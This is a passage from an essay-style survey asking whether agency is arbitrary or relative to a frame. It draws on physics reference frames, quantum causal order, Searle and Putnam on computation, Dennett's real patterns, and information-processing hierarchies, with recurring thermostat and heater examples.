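The claims about boundaries and causes refer to "plausible" choices, which implies that other choices are implausible and that something other than whim separates the two. Abel and colleagues also ask how to choose an appropriate frame, and suggest predictive power as one possible principle, so they seem to think some choices are better than others.

"Arbitrary" may have the sense it has when mathematicians say "take an arbitrary triangle". On this reading, the claim is only that a system's inputs and outputs don't determine the frame. The evidence supports that well, but it leaves open whether anything else favours one frame over another.

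Ordinary reasons can rule out a frame. The zero reward fits every behaviour and so predicts none, so anyone who wants a prediction will drop it. The jammed heater stays on whatever the weather. One could describe it as adapting by saying that it switches every day between two strange rules, "on only on odd dates" and "on only on even dates". That description is true, but the switches don't respond to anything, and Abel and colleagues introduced adaptation as the influence of inputs on outputs. By that standard the heater doesn't adapt, whichever changes one counts as meaningful.

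Other choices are harder to settle. Orseau and colleagues doubled the length penalty on goals without deriving the factor of two, and nobody has a formula for how long to wait before deciding that a mouse has failed to adapt. Such choices may be arbitrary within some range. Their practical importance depends on how much the answer changes within that range, and in a clear case such as the jammed heater it may not change at all.

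### Four things agency could be relative to

People who call agency relative have at least four different things in mind:

| Agency is relative to | How to settle a disagreement | Example | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a stated division | state the division, then check | the thermostat controls the match between heater and weather, the switch doesn't | Garrabrant and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues, for a list of variables |
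| what an observer knows and can compute | compare what each observer can predict | the engineer's goal helps the resident predict, but not her apprentice | Demski; Orseau and colleagues |
| a purpose | ask which division serves it | a coach treats the team as the agent, a midfielder the single player | Sutton and Barto |
| nothing that constrains it | impossible | anyone's verdict on anything is as good as any other | Abel and colleagues, if "arbitrary" has its everyday meaning |

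Only the bottom row would make agency arbitrary, and the evidence that Abel and colleagues present belongs in the rows above it. Their examples about boundaries and causal variables show that one has to state a division between agent and environment before checking anything. Their zero-reward example concerns which descriptions are useful for prediction. Their discussion of adaptation shows that the word covers several abilities, each of which one can test.

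The rows can also combine. A landlord's purpose, such as cutting a heating bill, can give him a reason to treat the tenant and the thermostat as one agent. Whether that agent can keep the bill below a certain amount is then a matter of fact, which the tenant can check.

### What physics does with frames

Physicists also describe motion relative to a frame, and this doesn't make motion a matter of opinion. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30. Her speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform, and neither is the real one. But anyone who knows one of these speeds and the speed of the train can calculate the other. Observers on the train and on the platform also agree about some things, such as how fast she is moving away from her seat.

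A quantity can even stay the same when everything that goes into it changes. In special relativity, a particle's energy $E$ and momentum $p$ both depend on the frame, but its mass $m$ doesn't. In units where the speed of light is 1,

$$
E^2 - p^2 = m^2
$$

A particle that has energy 5 and momentum 3 for one observer has energy 4 and momentum 0 for another who travels alongside it. Both observers get $5^2 - 3^2 = 4^2 - 0^2 = 16$, so they agree that its mass is 4.

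Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on the frame because each of its four conditions does. The example of mass shows that this conclusion doesn't automatically follow. For conditions that must all hold at once, it does follow if one can choose each commitment independently, and if each condition holds under some choice and fails under another. It is unclear whether sensible commitments are that independent. For instance, drawing a boundary around the resident already limits which variables can count as the resident's actions.

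There are some rules for changing one Cartesian frame into another. Transposing a frame swaps agent and environment without losing information, but other changes do lose some. If the thermostat commits to ignoring its sensor, for example, the resulting frame doesn't show that there was a sensor. The wider frames of Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet, so someone who changes the standard of adaptation has to start the assessment again.

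People who draw the boundary in different places can still agree on some things. When agent and environment swap places, empowerment and plasticity swap as well, so their sum stays the same. Whether an agent controls a property doesn't depend on the level of detail, as long as one can state the property at both levels. Jiang's revised performance guarantee still holds after certain moves of the boundary. Switching the heater on by hand doesn't change the weather, whether one calls the heater or the weather the agent.

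But whether something is an agent is not among these invariants. "Agent" currently resembles "at rest", since every train is at rest in some frame. Acceleration is different, because a passenger can feel the train brake with her eyes shut. To show that agency is more like acceleration, someone would have to define which frames are admissible and prove that the same things count as agents in all of them. Abel and colleagues don't define admissible frames, so for now nobody can prove or refute this.

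### Agents as groupings of data

Quantum theory has a more complete set of rules, although for a very minimal notion of agent. Grinbaum's *Agency under indefinite causality* starts with two kinds of data, inputs (such as an instrument's setting) and outputs (such as the result it shows). At first, no data point belongs to anyone. Grouping some inputs and outputs under the name "Alice" makes Alice an agent, and she needs no goals or consciousness.

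Grinbaum does not consider the grouping arbitrary, because the theory determines which groupings are allowed. A grouping must not allow paradoxes such as a time traveller killing his own grandfather. An agent must also have both inputs and outputs that remain identifiable as hers when she repeats the experiment, so a single measurement result is not an agent. Grinbaum objects to putting all the data into one group, much as the "everything" frame puts all the heater worlds under one agent, because this would erase the causal relations that the theory is supposed to describe.

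Someone can then lose the status of agent when the perspective changes. In the quantum switch, a particle passes through Alice's laboratory and Bob's, and a second quantum system controls the order. If that system is in a superposition, a combination of both its states, the order is indefinite. In Bob's description, his own operation happens at one time, while Alice's is spread over times before and after it. No transformation that keeps Bob's sequence of events intact can gather her operation into one moment, so Alice doesn't count as an agent in his perspective, though she does in her own. Grinbaum calls two observers "friends" if each one's operations have a definite time in the other's description.

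Regrouping the data can also change which causal explanations fit them. In the Lugano process, each of three agents is in both the past and the future of the other two. Their results are more strongly correlated than any definite order of events, or any random mixture of orders, would allow. But a laboratory circuit that reproduces the process needs two more agents, one at the beginning and one at the end, and the correlations among all five stay within that limit.

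So agency here is relative to a stated grouping, and exact rules determine which groupings are allowed and when a change of perspective removes an agent. This is more than Abel and colleagues can offer. These rules probably don't help with the heater, though. Events in a house have a definite order, so rules against causal paradox would exclude very few ways of dividing the house.

### Agency as physics left out

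Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, explains why a complete physical description contains no agents. On this account, to call something an agent is to ignore some of the physical links that explain what it does. For example, a person pushing a piston can compress a gas and heat it, and so can a wind driving air down a mountainside. Someone who studies only the gas can treat both the person and the wind as agents, because the study leaves out what makes them push.

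Rovelli distinguishes several kinds of agent by why the links are left out. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an external agent for someone who studies the Moon's surface and doesn't care where meteorites come from. A computer that controls a door is an internal agent, whose workings we could reconstruct. A man deciding whether to open the door is an independent agent, because his workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. The meteorite's status depends on the observer's purpose, while the man's status, like the heating engineer's, depends on what observers can work out. Leaving out links also explains the free choice built into a Cartesian frame, whose rows list what an agent could do when the modeller doesn't ask what determines the row.

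One can't leave out just anything. The temperature of the heated room follows from whether the heater is on and whether the window is open. To predict 22 °C with the window shut, someone needs to know that the heater is on, but not why.

Rovelli also derives a physical cost of choosing. Picking one of $N$ alternatives produces $\log_2 N$ bits of information, and entropy, a measure of disorder, has to rise by at least as much. In the model, the agent is a warm body that now and then passes heat to one of $N$ cooler parts of the world. Which part received the heat is the new information, and without a temperature difference there is no choice. Anyone can check this condition, whatever their perspective, but it excludes very little. When one joule of heat passes from a radiator at 60 °C (333 K) to a room at 14 °C (287 K), entropy rises by

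$$
\frac{1}{287} - \frac{1}{333} \approx 0.00048 \text{ joules per kelvin}
$$

That is enough for about $5 \times 10^{19}$ bits, and the choice between on and off needs one.

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, object that if every interacting system is an agent, the word adds nothing to "interaction". They propose instead that an agent is a system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. Their account also makes agency relative to a level of description. An atom can qualify if one regards it as a collection of particles, but not if one regards it as a single thing without parts, and both an ant and its anthill can be agents. The threshold is still low, since even one electron could in principle qualify by sorting its interactions according to position and spin. But once the level of description is stated, they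 treat it as an empirical question which systems build and use models.

### Walls and rocks that compute anything

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle argues that some features belong to things themselves, while others exist only because an observer assigns them. Hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks, but nothing is a computer until somebody counts some of its physical states as 0 and others as 1. Searle says that, by the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program.

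The argument is about computation, but it extends easily to agency. Nothing in the physics of a bent metal strip makes it the belief that the room is cold. The argument applies less to whether something is a thermostat because, as Searle points out, we define thermostats by the physical effects they produce, so relabelling a wall's molecules can't turn it into one.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how such relabelling works for a rock. Suppose a thermostat was on, off, off and on over four days. A rock changes slightly all the time, so it was in a different physical state on each of those days, $p_1$ to $p_4$. If we define "on" as "$p_1$ or $p_4$" and "off" as "$p_2$ or $p_3$", the rock was also on, off, off and on.

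David Chalmers replied that a system implements a program only if it would also have behaved correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. Ten days of cold or mild weather can come in $2^{10}$ sequences, and a working thermostat gives the right output for every one. The rock's labels were written afterwards to fit one sequence and would give the same output whatever the weather. Putting an ice pack on the rock, for example, doesn't turn $p_2$ into $p_1$. Chalmers found that a system with a clock and a dial can meet this requirement for simple programs, so he also required the parts of the physical state to correspond to the parts of the program's state.

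Requiring a claim of agency to hold in counterfactual circumstances rules out treating a rock as a thermostat, but it still leaves too many goals that could be attributed to a system. Every deterministic policy is the uniquely best one for some imagined environment, and the requirement doesn't help because a policy already specifies what to do in circumstances that never arise. Some other criterion is needed to separate sensible goals from contrived ones.

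Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation could exclude the wall, but says the deeper problem is that someone still has to assign the 0s and 1s. Someone does have to assign them, just as someone has to choose a reference frame to measure speed. But once an engineer has said which voltage counts as 1 and which as 0, anyone can test whether a circuit adds correctly. So the argument gives no reason to think that agency is only a matter of opinion. It does give a reason to be careful about explanation. If "the thermostat believes the room is cold" is a label we attach to the bent strip, the label can help us predict what the heater will do, but it is the strip that closes the circuit.

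### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a test of when such a description captures something real. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones, so the whole looks like a row of black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. It can be sent in fewer as the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" plus a list of the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

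The saving shrinks as errors accumulate. If a fraction $q$ of the dots have the wrong colour at random, the exceptions cost about

$$
900 \times \big(-q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)\big) \text{ bits}
$$

That is about 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 when 25% are. At 50% it is the full 900 bits, so no pattern remains.

Dennett argues that giving a picture a short name, such as "F", doesn't show that the picture can be compressed. The description has to belong to a general system, and a system that can name every possible picture of 900 dots needs names of up to 900 bits. The same argument applies to the rock, because its labels only restate the record they were made to fit and so don't shorten it.

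The heater passes this test. For the thermostat that works nine days out of ten, listing "on" or "off" for each of 100 days takes 100 bits. Given the weather, the rule "on if cold, wrong about one day in ten" reduces this to about 47 bits, plus a few for the rule itself. The description "it wants the room comfortable and fails about one day in ten" saves just as much. So the regularity is real, but we can't use the saving to decide whether to call it a goal or a switching rule. Describing a goal is clearly shorter only when the rule is very long, as with a strong Go program.

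An observer's knowledge and purposes still affect which patterns they notice and use, but not whether those patterns exist. Dennett notes that chess experts can take in a position from a real game at a glance but lose much of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss, but those patterns "would be there all along". Which errors we are willing to ignore also depends on our interests.

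The length of a description also depends on the language used to write it. Translating between two general languages adds only a fixed length, which matters little for a long record but can determine which description is shorter for a ten-day record of a heater. Many patterns that shorten a description a little are also of no interest. Dennett makes a similar point about abstract objects with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it has no use in any science. Shah's frame for the atmosphere is a well-defined mathematical object in the same way.

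### Why people agree about agents

If agency depends on the observer, it is surprising that observers agree so often about what is an agent. Wentworth, in *Yes, It’s Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, compares this with the evolution of crabs. Different crabs come from separate lineages, which explains their differences but makes their similarities puzzling. In the same way, the intentional stance explains why people sometimes disagree about what is an agent, but not why nearly everyone counts humans as agents and rocks as non-agents.

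Wentworth thinks the stance is right but incomplete. He suggests that the usual answer to such puzzles is that the world contains some structure that people with many different goals find useful to recognise. He does not say what the structure is in this case, and warns that whether people agree is an empirical question. People seem to mean quite different things by "consciousness", for example. He recommends asking people for examples instead of definitions, because they are bad at defining the words they use.

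A commenter on the essay objects to calling agency subjective. People once disagreed about whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid, but it turned out to be something definite, whereas what counts as "hot" depends on how a particular body is tuned. An orange is still an orange to someone who knows the position of every atom in it, and the commenter thinks the same is true of agents. As evidence, the commenter suggests that agents take in order from their surroundings and use it to produce the order they care about. But a heater also takes in orderly energy and uses it to keep a room warm, and asking whether it "cares about" the warmth brings us back to the question of which systems have goals.

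We can't use agreement among humans to decide whether agency is like oranges or like "hot", because humans also agree quite well about what is hot. In *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, Evans treats measurement in physics as similar to "hot". He argues that how we split the world into a measured system, an apparatus and an environment depends on our physical make-up and on what we can find out. Measurement results are public because we share that make-up. If agency worked the same way, nobody could choose the boundaries at will, since nobody chooses their nervous system, but observers built differently could draw other boundaries without making a mistake.

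Observers who are not built like us would provide better evidence than agreement among humans. If they also found that attributing goals shortened their descriptions of people but not of rocks, that would favour the view that some boundaries between agent and environment are natural. Human agreement about what counts as an agent also covers mainly the easy cases. Opinions differ about thermostats, companies and anthills, which are the cases people want help deciding.

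### Whether this makes agency a property of perspective

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to Abel and colleagues that if agency depends on the frame, it is a property of the perspective instead of the system, and so can't be objective. The objection holds if nothing constrains the choice of frame. It fails against the weaker views, because a property can depend on both a system and something else and still be objective. For example, a heater's weight depends on which planet it is on, but anyone there can measure it with a scale.

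Kagan and colleagues want a measure that depends only on how a system processes information, and they sort systems into three classes. Class I systems pass their input on without changing it in kind, so you can work out the input from the output, apart from noise. Class II systems transform their input irreversibly by a fixed rule. Class III systems also transform their input, but the rule changes with the system's own activity. They propose that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that being in Class III isn't enough.

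Their treatment of thermostats shows how hard it is to avoid using a frame. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although a bang-bang controller is also either fully on or fully off. They may be thinking of a device that switches on at one temperature and off at a higher one, which gives it a simple memory. But the class of an ordinary thermostat depends on how one describes the input. If the input is "cold" or "mild", one can recover it from whether the heater is on, which suggests Class I. If the input is a temperature in degrees, the heater could be on at either 3 °C or 9 °C, so the change is irreversible, which suggests Class II.

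A system's class also depends on where the boundary is drawn. A thermostat with a fixed rule is not in Class III, but a thermostat together with a resident who learns to set it differently is. The classes are still useful, because someone who states the boundary and the inputs can apply them and get an answer that others can check. Agency relative to a stated division can be objective in this sense.

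### Starting from the agent

Ohmura and colleagues point out that requiring an external agent to separate a system from its surroundings leads to an infinite regress, since that agent would need another agent to separate it from its own surroundings. This is a serious problem for the view that being an agent consists in being treated as one. It is less serious for the view that agency is relative to a division. A train has a speed relative to the platform even when the platform is empty, and a thermostat can meet or fail a condition relative to a division that nobody has written down. People have to pick a division to ask whether the thermostat meets the condition, but the answer for that division doesn't depend on anyone picking it.

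Jessica Taylor avoids the regress by taking as basic an agent that can observe, think and act, whereas most accounts begin with physics and then look for agents in it. Taylor explains causes and physical laws in terms of what the agent could do. On this account, "if someone strikes the match, it will light" is a claim that an agent can refute by striking the match and watching it fail to light. An agent who can't reach the match can't test the claim. A physical law is a larger set of such claims, each of which an agent could refute by some action and observation.

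An agent can test where the boundary between itself and its body lies. If it suspects that it runs on a certain computer, it can compare what it saw and did with the computer's recorded inputs and outputs, and a single mismatch refutes the idea. It may also find that it runs on two computers at once, which fits the case of the two robots with the same code. The agent can't create a paradox by learning what the computer is about to do and then doing something else, because it can't learn this in time. To find out what the computer will do at noon, it has to simulate the computer up to noon, and noon has passed by the time it finishes.

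This starting point makes the line between agent and environment less a matter of choice, because an agent doesn't select what it can do and see. It also gives a reason why every test for agency in this field seems to presuppose an agent somewhere, even if it is only the experimenter holding the ice pack. But it doesn't show how to identify an agent from the outside. Taylor's agent can check which computer it runs on by comparing its own observations with the record. A resident who wonders whether the thermostat is an agent has only the thermostat's record, and must still decide what to count as its observations and actions.
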